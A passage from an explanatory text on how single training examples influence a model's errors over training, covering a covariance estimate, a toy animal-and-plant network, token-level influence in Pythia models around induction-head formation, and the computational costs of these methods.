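to the covariance, where each $\mu$ is the average error on that example under that solution. Suppose the switch lowers the average error by 0.8 on $i$ and by 0.4 on $j$. With half the copies on each side, the term is $0.25 \cdot 0.32 = 0.08$. With 95% on one side, it is only about 0.015.

In one experiment, a small network learned the features of animals and plants. It first learned to separate animals from plants, and during this stage training on "dog" reduced the error on "sparrow". Later, as it learned to separate mammals from birds, training on "dog" increased the error on "sparrow". The influence peaked as the network began to learn each new distinction. Retraining the network without "dog" and comparing the errors over time showed a similar pattern. In a further experiment, removing data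 had the largest effect during the stage when its influence was highest.

In Pythia models, they measured the influence between individual tokens and again found peaks and changes of sign, some around the time induction heads form. They matched the peaks to changes researchers already knew about, so the warning about retrospective evidence applies here.

Computing influence for single tokens takes no extra work, because the model already produces an error for every token. Sampling takes the most computation, because each checkpoint needs its own set of copies and every copy has to process all the texts we want to compare. Retraining without one example is a more direct test, but it takes a full training run for each example.

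Nobody seems to have measured this for subject–verb agreement, but a text like "the cabinets are open" could plausibly help early in training and hurt later. While a model is learning to match the verb to the nearest noun, the text would help it learn a useful rule. Once the model is learning to look for the subject, the same text could push it toward the incorrect "are" after "The key to the cabinets".
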